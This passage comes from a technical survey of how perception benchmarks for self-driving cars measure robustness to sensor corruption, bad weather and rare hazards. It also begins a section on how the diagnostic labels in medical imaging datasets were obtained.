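The averages also give every type of fault equal weight. Only four of the 27 types are weather, while eight alter the objects themselves, for example by stretching them or removing some of their lidar points. Nobody chose these proportions to match how often a car meets each fault or how dangerous that fault is. A higher average therefore shows that a detector did better on these faults overall, but one cannot calculate from it how often the detector would fail on the road.

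### Corruption error and resilience rate

Researchers use two main summaries, and they can give opposite impressions of the same detector. Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a detector's errors with those of a chosen baseline detector. For corruption i, with scores between 0 and 1 at severities l,

CE(i) = Σ (1 − score(i, l)) / Σ (1 − baseline score(i, l))

where both sums run over the severities. The mCE is the average of CE over all corruptions, as a percentage. The baseline scores 100, and lower is better.

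Mean resilience rate (mRR) measures how much of its own clean score a detector keeps. With three severities,

RR(i) = Σ score(i, l) / (3 × clean score)

and mRR is the average over all corruptions. Higher is better.

Suppose one detector's score falls from 0.50 on clean frames to 0.30 on corrupted ones, and another's falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The second keeps 70% of its score and the first only 60%, so the second is more robust by this measure, but it is still the worse detector on corrupted frames. With the first as the baseline, the second has a corruption error of 0.72/0.70, or 103%.

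This happens with real detectors. Xie and colleagues report the nuScenes detection score (NDS) of the camera detectors DETR3D and Sparse4D. The table's average score on corrupted data is the clean score multiplied by mRR.

| | Clean NDS | mRR | Average corrupted NDS | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 70.8% | 0.299 | 100.00 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55.0% | 0.299 | 100.01 |

Sparse4D and DETR3D perform equally well under corruption, but Sparse4D is much better in clear conditions. DETR3D would seem the safer choice if judged by resilience rate alone. The camera detector with the highest resilience rate, 76.9%, had a clean NDS of only 0.262 and averaged about 0.20 under corruption.

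Resilience rate is still useful for finding detectors that depend heavily on good conditions. The smaller version of BEVerse had a higher NDS than DETR3D on clean data, 0.467 against 0.422. In simulated darkness, it kept only 13% of its score, about 0.06, while DETR3D kept 66%, or 0.28.

Corruption error avoids the problem with resilience rate, but averaging it across conditions can hide a weakness in one of them. The best detector in the comparison, a version of SOLOFusion, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 92.9. Its corruption errors were 102.2 in darkness and 106.6 in snow, both worse than the baseline's 100. It made up for this mainly with lower errors when cameras failed or images were blurred.

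Results can also depend on the dataset. Kong and colleagues found that the lidar detector SECOND had an mCE of 95.9 on KITTI but 121.4 on Waymo, with a version of CenterPoint as the baseline on both. SECOND was therefore more robust than the baseline on KITTI but much less robust on Waymo. The difference was even greater for GFNet, a segmentation network, when the researchers simulated interference from other cars' lidars. Its errors were 199% of the baseline's on one dataset and 45% on another.

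Both summaries have the same faults as the score they are calculated from. Xie and colleagues trained a version of BEVFusion on cameras and lidar, then tested it without the lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car. Its mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.079, a loss of 88%. Its NDS fell only from 0.714 to 0.334, because half of NDS depends on how accurately the detector describes the objects it does find. By NDS, the detector kept 47% of its performance even though it had stopped finding most objects. For safety, it is more useful to know the share of pedestrians and vehicles that a detector finds in each condition and at each distance, but these benchmarks' main tables rarely include it.

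### When one sensor has to cover for another

The BEVFusion result shows that having both cameras and lidar doesn't automatically provide redundancy. Developers often justify using several kinds of sensor on the grounds that lidar can find what a camera misses and vice versa. But when the combined version lost its lidar, its mAP was only 0.079, compared with 0.356 for a version trained only on cameras. Training had apparently made the combined detector dependent on lidar. When it lost the cameras instead, its mAP was still 0.625. None of the combined detectors that Xie and colleagues tested worked with no lidar points at all.

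A degraded sensor can also be worse than a missing one. BEVFusion had an NDS of 0.693 with lidar alone, but only 0.679 with lidar and artificially darkened camera images.

In six of their 16 corruption types, Liu and colleagues paired a camera fault with a separate lidar fault. Losing camera images or losing lidar points from dark objects had little effect alone, but losing both did much more damage, so testing each fault separately would have overstated the detectors' robustness. The detector Is-Fusion had the best NDS on clean frames, at 74.0 compared with 72.9 for CMT, but it averaged about 46 over the corruptions, compared with 49 for CMT.

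In collaborative perception, one car's fault can spread to others. The supplement to *RCP-Bench* compares cars that share camera data with a car that works alone. All figures are average precision at an overlap of at least 0.5.

| | Every car's cameras clean | Other cars' cameras darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Car working alone | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| V2VNet | 46.6 | 18.1 |
| V2X-ViT | 58.6 | 33.0 |
| Late fusion | 68.4 | 35.7 |

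V2VNet and V2X-ViT combine intermediate data from each car's neural network, and they performed worse than a car working alone when the other cars sent bad data. With late fusion, each car detects objects by itself and shares only the results. Other cars with darkened cameras then contributed almost nothing but did no harm. But when every car's cameras were dark, late fusion scored 0.05. Sharing data among similar sensors gives little protection against a condition that affects all of them, such as nightfall.

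### Weather recorded on real roads

*ACDC*, a segmentation dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021, is one of two datasets of real bad weather that became standard references. It contains 4,006 images, divided evenly among fog, night, rain and snow. Each has a matching image of the same place in normal conditions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the weather from that of the location. The labels also mark regions that even a person can't identify with certainty, so researchers can test whether a network assigns them low confidence.

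Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe to collect data for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020). They recorded with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera that suppresses reflections from nearby fog. They also made recordings in a fog chamber. The dataset shows how one weather condition affects several sensors at once, which is hard to simulate consistently.

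Wang and colleagues designed S2R-Bench to compare real and simulated bad weather. They drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing over five weeks in the winter of 2023–24, with a camera, a lidar and two radars. The real recordings include 3,404 frames of light or moderate snow, 1,604 of fog and 600 of strong light. The researchers then applied four existing simulation tools, including those of Dong and colleagues and Kong and colleagues, to recordings from normal weather.

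The comparison reveals effects that the simulations leave out. Real snow can cover the lens with ice or water droplets, and the cars that a detector must find have snow on them. A change in temperature can mist the camera. Wang and colleagues also describe noticeable differences between real and simulated frames of corresponding conditions. But the simulated frames show different streets and traffic from the real ones, so weather isn't the only difference.

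A test road lets researchers use real weather while keeping the scene the same. *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a 2025 paper, introduced the SensorRainFall dataset, recorded on the Virginia Smart Road, a closed road with equipment that produces rain. An instrumented car recorded the same kinds of target in clear weather and in controlled rain, both in daylight, and the researchers knew the exact distance to the target in every frame. Any change in detection therefore has far fewer possible causes than it would on a public road.

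The paper's measure, also called Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), is the greatest distance at which a detector still finds an object reliably. A detector attaches a confidence S to each detection, which fluctuates from frame to frame and tends to fluctuate differently as the distance grows. For a confidence threshold c and a required probability p,

PCD(c, p) = the largest distance d at which P(S(d) > c) ≥ p

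As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the required probability is 90%, and the confidence at each distance is normally distributed. At 60 metres, the confidence averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it almost always exceeds the threshold. At 90 metres, it averages 0.60, still above the threshold, but the standard deviation is 0.12, so it exceeds the threshold only about 80% of the time. The PCD therefore lies between 60 and 90 metres. Averaging the PCD over a range of thresholds and probabilities gives the mean PCD.

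Unlike mAP, PCD is measured in metres, so it can be used to calculate how hard a car would need to brake. Suppose that rain cuts the PCD from 60 to 35 metres for a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the braking formula introduced earlier gives a deceleration of 4.6 m/s² at 60 metres and 8.7 m/s² at 35 metres. The latter is more than most tyres can deliver on a wet road.

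PCD also has limits. It requires many frames at known distances, which a test road can provide but an ordinary dataset usually cannot. Frames from one approach also resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate encounters. A 90% chance of detection in a single frame may be enough if the misses are scattered, but not if they all occur in the same second.

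### Do synthetic results carry over?

Corruption benchmarks are useful for choosing between detectors if the ones that do best in artificial fog also do best in real fog. The most influential evidence against this comes from ordinary image classification. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as those in newly collected photographs.

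Their argument relied on effective robustness, which is how much better a classifier does on altered images than its accuracy on clean images would predict. Classifiers that do well on clean images usually do well on altered ones too, simply because they are better classifiers. Suppose that classifiers with a clean accuracy of 80% typically score 60% on a natural shift. One that scores 65% has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. A synthetic test adds to what the clean score already shows only if it can identify this extra robustness.

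Driving benchmarks have the same problem. Dong and colleagues found that detectors' scores on corrupted frames correlate strongly with their scores on clean ones, and that their performance in synthetic weather is consistent with their performance in real bad weather. This consistency is encouraging, but if clean accuracy determines most of the ranking in both cases, the rankings would agree even with unrealistic artificial fog.

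In one of two attempts to validate their corruptions, Xie and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel values in synthetic and real images, including images from ACDC, and found similar trends. This is weak evidence, because their results show that pixel distributions are a poor guide to difficulty. Motion blur hardly changed the distribution but caused a large drop in performance, while added brightness changed it considerably but had little effect on performance.

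In their other, more informative test, they trained a camera detector, FCOS3D, only on daytime recordings from nuScenes and tested it on real night recordings. Its NDS fell from 0.387 by day to 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruptions to the training data raised the night score to 0.125, so the artificial images must have something in common with real darkness. But the night score was still less than a third of the daytime score, and an improvement in one detector doesn't establish that the benchmark ranks different detectors correctly.

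Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D only on dry scenes and found that real rain reduced its mAP by 28%. Dong and colleagues found that synthetic rain reduced it by 46%, even though nuScenes training data normally include some rain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training data and test scenes, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the simulation's error. It still suggests that the drop in mAP on artificially corrupted frames is a poor estimate of the drop on the road.

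Two synthetic benchmarks can give conflicting results. In simulated motion blur, Dong and colleagues measured an mAP of 19.8 for BEVFormer and 11.1 for DETR3D, a large lead for BEVFormer. Xie and colleagues measured an NDS of 0.270 for BEVFormer and 0.266 for DETR3D, nearly a tie. The different metrics may explain part of the disagreement, as may the different ways of blurring images. At most one of these results can be a good guide to performance in real blur.

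The simulation itself may cause some failures. *Neural radiance fields* (NeRFs) generate new views of a recorded scene. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2024) shows a version of BEVFormer that missed even nearby cars in poor renderings. After additional training on similar images, the model did better on such renderings and no worse on real images. The original failure was therefore due at least as much to the unfamiliar look of the renderings as to any difficulty in the scene.

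Developers can also train their models on the corruptions used in the test. When Xie and colleagues added their benchmark's corruptions to the training data of a detector called BEVDet, its resilience rate rose from 59% to 82%, while its score on clean data fell slightly. They advise against such training for benchmark entries, but it is hard to prevent because anyone can download the software that produces the corruptions.

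Xie and colleagues, however, cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues that linked robustness to synthetic corruptions with improvements on real images. S2R-Bench could provide a more direct test for driving, but Wang and colleagues draw conclusions from it that are hard to reconcile. They argue that simulated benchmarks cannot assess robustness in real conditions, but also that their experiments confirm that simulation-based methods work in practice. Neither claim establishes whether the detectors that perform best in simulation also perform best in real conditions. To find out, researchers would need to test many detectors in matched real and simulated conditions and check whether scores on synthetic data predict real performance better than scores on clean data do.

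The best argument for synthetic tests is that they can isolate the cause of a failure, which is useful even if their rankings are inaccurate. Dong and colleagues point out that recorded datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors. If a detector does badly in Canadian snow, the cause may be the snow, the roads or an unfamiliar lidar. A synthetic corruption leaves everything else in the frame unchanged. Synthetic tests are also easy enough to repeat after every software update, and they can include faults that are difficult to arrange on a road, such as a precise misalignment of two sensors.

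This makes them good tools for finding faults. It is useful to know that BEVFusion nearly stops working without lidar, even if real lidars fail slightly differently, because the drop is large and its cause is clear. But small differences between detectors, or a claim that one "keeps 70% of its performance in fog", need confirmation on real recordings.

### Conditions that few tests include

Real faults tend to occur together. A car on a wet winter night may have a dirty lens, glare from oncoming headlights and spray from the truck ahead. Kong and colleagues state that they did not test combinations. Each combination in MSC-Bench pairs one camera fault with one lidar fault. The *RCP-Bench* supplement adds timing errors between cars to 13 other faults, partly because this combination is easy to simulate. With 27 fault types at five severities, there are 8,775 ways to combine two different types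 and far more ways to combine three.

Dirt is particularly hard to imitate. Kong and colleagues simulate dust and insects on a lidar by deleting beams at random. Each beam in a spinning lidar traces a ring around the car, so deleting one removes a thin ring of points. A patch of mud would block several neighbouring beams in one direction and could hide a whole pedestrian there. Random deletion may be easier for a detector to handle, even if it removes the same number of points.

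Tests of glare are also few and unconvincing. Dong and colleagues simulated strong sunlight by adding noise to lidar points in the direction of the sun and altering the camera images. Lidar detectors lost some accuracy, but the mAP of BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, remained at 41.7. The simulation was probably too mild, because real glare can hide part of an image completely and has been a factor in crashes on public roads. S2R-Bench has 600 real frames of strong light or overexposure, but at its average number of frames per recording, that is only about three minutes of driving.

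Most benchmarks also keep severity fixed within a scene. On the road, a lens may get dirty over an hour, and a sensor may slowly move out of alignment. Detectors that use earlier frames can compensate for a brief fault, but Xie and colleagues found that errors built up in one such detector when the corrupted frames continued, though its overall error was still lower than without the earlier frames. Testing the effects of such faults properly requires long recordings in which they develop gradually, but most current benchmarks use scenes of about 20 seconds.

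The largest omission is a test of whether the system detects that its perception is failing. A car whose cameras are failing could slow down, stop or ask a human driver to take over, but neither mCE nor mRR accounts for this. A detector that finds 30% of pedestrians in fog and warns the planner gets the same score as one that finds 30% and gives no warning, although the second is far more dangerous. ACDC's labels for uncertain regions are a step towards such a test, but they cover only single images. A driving test would also need to measure how soon the warning comes, how often it is false, and whether the car can still stop safely once warned.

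## Do driving benchmarks contain the objects and scenes that are rare on the road?

A car can meet objects that were not in its training data, such as cargo lying on a motorway. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites reports of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States from road debris, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost cargo. Ordinary driving recordings contain few such scenes, so researchers search large collections for them, put objects on real roads, edit images or build the scenes in a simulator.

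### What counts as a corner case?

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gives an early definition of a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location", but leaves open what counts as predictable or relevant. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts corner cases for cameras into five levels by how hard they should be to detect.

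| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the sensor reading | A leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow, traffic on the left |
| Object | A single unfamiliar thing | A bear, a person with a walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree, a demonstration |
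| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The scenario level includes familiar but dangerous situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, and new but harmless ones, such as joining a motorway for the first time. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to radar and lidar and added a layer for problems that come from the model itself. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses a version of the scheme that separates hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, from physical effects, such as dirt on the lens.

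The levels are useful for planning a test. Breitenstein and colleagues describe their examples in enough detail to stage and film them, and a developer can check whether a dataset covers each level. But Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, reject the levels because they don't account for what a particular system has learned. They also consider a list of examples subjective and too short to cover the variety of real roads. The older scheme classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, for instance, although BMW and Daimler have sold automated systems that work only in traffic jams.

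Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. If x is a sensor reading, y its correct label and P the distribution of the training data, the reading is a corner case when

P(x, y) ≈ 0

A corner case is an input unlike almost all of the training data. A semantic corner case is an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image. A covariate corner case is an image that looks unfamiliar as a whole but contains known kinds of object. For a network trained only on Cityscapes, which has no bad weather, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case and heavy fog would be a covariate one. Fog would stop being a corner case once the developer added enough foggy images to the training data.

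This definition suits perception better than the older one, but it measures familiarity rather than danger. A person completely hidden behind a trailer creates a dangerous situation no matter how many pedestrians are in the training data, because no camera can capture her. Schmidt and colleagues say that such cases require information from earlier frames or prior knowledge, and leave them to future work.

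Nobody can calculate P directly for camera images, so Schmidt and colleagues approximate it by comparing a network's internal features for a new image with its features for the training images. This directly tests whether a system can recognise unfamiliar conditions. With Cityscapes as the training data, their method separated ordinary images from the bad-weather images in ACDC with an AUROC of 99.9%. Averaging the per-pixel uncertainty from a segmentation network gave only 44.9% for one network and 29.5% for another, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The ACDC images also show different streets from those in Cityscapes, which may have made them easier to recognise.

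On Cityscapes images with three densities of artificial fog added, the AUROC was 67.8% for the thinnest fog and 98.5% for the densest. Denser fog also harmed segmentation more, so the warnings were most reliable when segmentation was worst.

### How to score an object that has no class

A detector can name only the classes it was trained on, so benchmarks for unknown objects test whether a model can locate an object without naming it. The model estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an obstacle or an unfamiliar object, and the benchmark compares these estimates with an outline drawn by a person.

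| | Source of the objects | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | Researchers placed them on real roads | 112 video sequences, 2,104 labelled frames |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | Researchers pasted them into Cityscapes images | 1,030 images |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (2019) | A selection from Lost and Found with fuller labels | 375 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (2021) | Real photographs of unusual objects | 100 images |
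| CODA (2022) | Real driving recordings | 1,500 scenes |

For the Lost and Found dataset, Pinggera and colleagues put 37 kinds of object, including a tyre, a pallet and a toy car, on roads at 13 locations. They recorded around Stuttgart, mostly in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). These places look quite different from a motorway, where debris is most dangerous.

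Their own detector relied on the slightly different views from two cameras rather than on learning what the objects look like. For each small patch of the image, it tested whether a flat road surface or an upright surface fit the data better. It could detect objects 5 cm high from 20 metres away. Over the whole test, it covered on average about 40% of each obstacle's pixels, with three false alarms per frame. The fastest version could process 20 frames per second, which would mean 60 false alarms a second, although software could remove many by comparing successive frames. The researchers did not count objects lower than 5 cm as hazards. In one difficult scene, every method they compared missed a piece of squared timber.

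In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tested whether segmentation networks can flag unfamiliar objects. They pasted animals, furniture and other objects with no Cityscapes class into street scenes. In one example, the network labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence. They also used real images from Lost and Found, after removing sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes already has classes for those. For Fishyscapes Web, they pasted in newly uploaded internet pictures and planned to replace them every three months.

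The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of four methods. The confidence method treats a low probability for the network's top class as a sign of an unfamiliar object. The extra-class method trains the network on Cityscapes regions that have no class. The feature density method measures how unusual the network's internal features are. The Dirichlet method trains the network to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

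| | Real objects | Pasted, Static | Pasted, Web, March 2019 | Pasted, Web, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Extra class | 10.3 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Feature density | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Dirichlet | 34.3 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 |

Feature density was the best method on the pasted objects in March but nearly failed on real ones. Part of the gap arises because the real obstacles are small. Random guessing scored 0.3% on the real images, compared with 2.5% on Fishyscapes Static. Feature density had probably also been reacting in part to traces of the editing. Its score fell by almost half in the June test, after the researchers improved the blending, for example by adding motion blur and glow effects. The new objects were not harder for every method, since the extra-class method did slightly better in June.

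Blum and colleagues also report how many ordinary pixels a method flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the real images, the lowest rate was 22.1%. About three in every 1,000 pixels belonged to an unfamiliar object, so the method would flag nearly all of those along with about 220 ordinary ones. Only about 1% of the flagged pixels would belong to an unfamiliar object, so a car could not drive if it braked for every flagged pixel.

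*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses only real images, so its unfamiliar objects show no traces of pasting. Its anomaly track counts such objects anywhere in the image. Its obstacle track covers only the drivable area ahead, which is closer to what a car needs.

Scores have risen considerably since then. Schmidt and colleagues report that their network, Prior2Former, reached an average precision of 66.6% on Lost and Found. When it found 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flagged 16.8% of ordinary pixels. The 34.3% from 2019 is only roughly comparable, because Blum and colleagues used a different selection of images. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page, which aggregates results, lists best scores of 96.3% on the anomaly track and 94.2% on the obstacle track. Aggregators can copy results wrongly or mix different test conditions, but if these figures are right, the benchmark has little room left to distinguish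 the best methods. Even then, the scores would not show that these methods rarely miss objects, because a large object contributes far more pixels than a small one, and 100 images contain few examples of any one hazard.

CODA, by Li, Chen and colleagues, tests object detection instead of segmentation. It contains unusual objects from more than 30 categories, found in existing recordings, including KITTI and nuScenes. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. Recall was low partly because the training labels had no class for many of the objects, but whatever the reason, the planner receives no detection for an object that the detector misses.

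### Rare events

Many dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects. A lane closed for construction is marked with ordinary cones and signs, and a collision usually involves ordinary cars. To test a system on such scenes, a benchmark has to score more than the detection of unfamiliar pixels.

PeSOTIF (2022) takes its name from "safety of the intended functionality", the engineering term for hazards that arise without any component breaking. It collects unusual traffic images from several sources and marks the objects that are likely to cause a perception error. A detector does well if it reports high uncertainty about these objects, a useful warning that ordinary average precision does not reward.

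DeepAccident (2023) simulates collisions because staging them with real people would be irresponsible. It contains 57,000 labelled frames, with sensor data from four vehicles and a roadside unit in each scenario. Systems must predict how other road users will move and whether an accident will follow. The simulator supplies the exact position of every object, including hidden vehicles, so the labels do not depend on what a person could see in the recording.

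Waymo's Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (2025) contains 4,021 segments, or about 12 hours, of real recordings of rare situations, of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. "End-to-end" means that one network turns camera images into a path for the car, with no separate list of detected objects to check. Similarity to the recorded driver's path is a poor standard for such a network, since waiting behind an obstacle may be as safe as driving around it. Human raters therefore scored several possible paths for a scene, and a network earns a high score if its path stays close to one they preferred.

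The rating allows more than one correct answer, but it depends on the raters' judgement of paths that no car drove. It also evaluates a perception system only through its effect on the path. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian but the car avoids them because it slowed down for a parked van, the failure will not show up in the score.

### One street, with and without a hazard

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines real recordings with artificial hazards. It defines 21 kinds of hazard in six groups, including people who suddenly emerge, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, examined 850 nuScenes scenes to find where each hazard could plausibly occur. Of the 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard, 3,446 were suitable.

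An image editor inserted the hazard into the relevant camera views and changed the rest of the street as little as possible. The vision-language model then checked the results, which left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected a random sample of 168 pairs and accepted 163. At that rate, about 95 pairs in the whole benchmark would be faulty, too few to explain the main results.

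Each planner predicts a path for the original scene and another for the edited one, given the same navigation command and the same history of the car's movement. For the edited scene, Luo and colleagues mark the area that the car must not enter and a required distance from it, because the recorded human path may run straight through the new hazard and so can't serve as the correct answer.

The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the car's predicted path enters the forbidden area. Hazard clearance compliance also penalises passing too close. For one scene it is

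- 0 if the path enters the area
- min(d / d_safe, 1) otherwise

where d is the smallest distance between the car and the area and d_safe is the required distance. Suppose that d_safe is 1 metre. If a planner enters the area in one scene, passes it at 0.6 metres in the second and at 3 metres in the third, its unsafe rate is 33% and its compliance is (0 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 53%.

All seven planners did badly, and the table shows four of them. The path change is the average distance between the paths a planner predicts with and without the hazard.

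| | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Path change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

ST-P3 stayed out of the forbidden area in only 21.9% of scenes, but it kept the full distance in almost all of them, with a compliance of 21.0%. OmniDrive stayed out in 16.6% of scenes but often passed too close, with a compliance of 9.5%. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest, so a strong reaction to a hazard is not necessarily a good one. Luo and colleagues show cases where a planner turned the wrong way or not far enough.

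The paired design gives better evidence of cause than a collection of unrelated rare scenes. If the planner's path is safe in the original scene and unsafe in the edited one, the edit must have caused the change, because nothing else differs. But the look of the edit may contribute as well as the hazard, as the pasted objects in Fishyscapes showed. Inserting a harmless object beside the road would show how much planners react to editing alone.

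The unsafe rates also do not predict how often these planners would crash, because each planner predicts its path once and cannot correct it as the car gets closer to the hazard. Luo and colleagues state that the test does not measure whether the whole route is valid, or whether the car is safe when its actions affect what happens next. The 850 scenes also make up the entire publicly labeled part of nuScenes, so planners trained on nuScenes have probably learned how the human driver continued along many of the same streets. This could make them more likely to drive through the hazard than they would be on an unfamiliar street.

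### Finding, staging and simulating rare scenes

Each source of rare scenes has a different weakness.

| Source | Realism | Control | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching fleet recordings | High | Low: the scene happened once | Only events that the fleet met and the search found |
| Staging objects on a road | High for the object, lower for the traffic around it | Moderate | Objects that researchers thought of and could place safely |
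| Pasting or editing images | Real street, artificial hazard | High | Hazards that the editor can draw convincingly |
| Simulation | Lowest for sensor data | Highest, including collisions | Objects and behaviour that someone has programmed |

Software that selects scenes from fleet recordings introduces a bias that is easy to overlook. A company can't have people watch millions of hours of driving, so it must use software to find the interesting parts. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest using a corner-case detector to choose training and test data. But if the detector mistakes a person in an odd costume for an advertising sign, it won't select the scene, and the test will miss an error it should find. Searching for hard braking by a human driver avoids this problem, but it misses hazards that the driver did not notice or that passed without harm.

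In simulation, an engineer can repeat a collision with a child at every speed and angle, but the simulated child may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. Luo and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to edit real scenes. Simulation is therefore a more convincing test of how a planner responds to a known set of objects than of whether a camera would have detected them.

These collections, like the hand-picked scenes of nuScenes, do not show how often a failure would occur on the road. To estimate that, a developer would have to weight the results by how often each kind of scene occurs. Developers can get those frequencies from fleet recordings for events that the search finds reliably, but not from staged or simulated scenes.

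### When the unknown becomes familiar

A public list of rare objects no longer tests how a network handles unfamiliar objects once developers train on it. Blum and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of images, A with familiar objects and B with unfamiliar ones. If both are public, a network can learn to separate A from B. It will get the same high score as a network that can separate A from everything else, but it may fail on an object in neither set.

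The test part of Lost and Found contains 35 kinds of object, but 26 of them also appear in the training part. This overlap made little difference to the geometric method of 2016, which did not learn what objects look like, but it leaves only nine kinds that are new to a network trained on the dataset. Training on the other 26 is still worthwhile, because a car should recognise a tyre on the road. However, the score then measures how well the network has learned about tyres and pallets rather than how it will respond to an object that nobody anticipated.

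Blum and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping most test images private and replacing the objects in Fishyscapes Web. Entrants had to submit a working program instead of results, so the organisers could test old entries on objects added later. Few other benchmarks have this protection, which requires organisers to keep maintaining the benchmark.

A list of hazard types can leak information even if the test images stay private. Luo and colleagues gave a vision-language model a written warning about each scene, which a second model wrote using their 21 hazard definitions. The share of acceptable decisions rose from 51.9% to 70.7%, and the share that were not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2%. The definitions gave the second model the kinds of hazard to look for, though not which one each scene contained. The improvement could be much smaller for a kind of hazard that isn't on the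 list.

Foundation models make it harder to define an unseen object. These are large networks that developers first train on broad collections of images or text and then adapt to a task such as driving. Sathyam and Li expect the models' general knowledge to help with rare and previously unseen situations, but they also warn of failures on unfamiliar inputs. A training set of a billion web images almost certainly includes tigers, sofas and overturned lorries, but it may not include a sofa in a motorway lane at night, at the distance and angle of a car's camera.

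For a network built on a foundation model trained on web images, "unseen" in most benchmarks means only that the driving data had no label for the object. Such a test is still useful, since knowledge from web images can prevent a real collision, but it doesn't show how the network handles objects that are missing from the web images too. The photographs in the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* came from the web, so a foundation model may have trained on the test pictures themselves. Developers who adapt someone else's foundation model often can't apply Schmidt and colleagues' definition, because it requires a known training distribution and they don't know what the model's training data contained. A stricter test would use objects built for the purpose and photographed after the network's training had ended.

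## What do the standard medical image datasets measure?

Medical image benchmarks consist of scans and photographs that hospitals took while caring for patients, each labeled with a diagnosis. They measure how often a classifier agrees with that diagnosis. Few people can tell whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and specialists often disagree, whereas almost anyone can check whether a box in a driving recording surrounds a pedestrian. How much a high score proves therefore depends on where the labels came from.

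### The main datasets and their labels

| | Size | Source | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 X-rays | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Text mining of reports |
| CheXpert | 224,316 X-rays | Stanford Hospital | Text mining; a panel of radiologists for the test set |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 X-rays | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Text mining of reports |
| MURA | 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands | Stanford Hospital | The radiologist who read the study |
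| HAM10000 (part of ISIC) | 10,015 skin photographs | Vienna and Queensland | Biopsy for just over half; otherwise follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy |
| EyePACS (2015 competition) | 88,702 retinal photographs | US screening clinics | One clinician per image |
| Messidor | 1,200 retinal photographs | Three French hospitals | Grading by specialists |
| Camelyon16 | 399 lymph node slides | Two Dutch hospitals | Pathologists, aided by a stain that marks tumour cells |

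In text mining, software searches the radiologist's written report for each finding and checks whether the sentence denies it, as in "no pneumothorax". This saves work because nobody has to look at the images again. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built *CheXpert* this way and gave vague phrases such as "possible pneumonia" a separate "uncertain" label. For their 500 test studies, they instead used the majority vote of five radiologists who examined the images. Language models can now do the searching. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract findings and their uncertainty from reports on arm X-rays. Expert labels remain scarce, as Peng (2025) points out in a review of radiology annotation.

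In dermatology, a biopsy gives much stronger evidence, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But doctors only biopsy lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions with a biopsy result look more like cancer than most moles do. The other benign lesions are labeled on weaker evidence. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the largest public archive of skin lesion photographs. In the dataset for its 2020 competition, every melanoma had a biopsy result, but many benign lesions did not.

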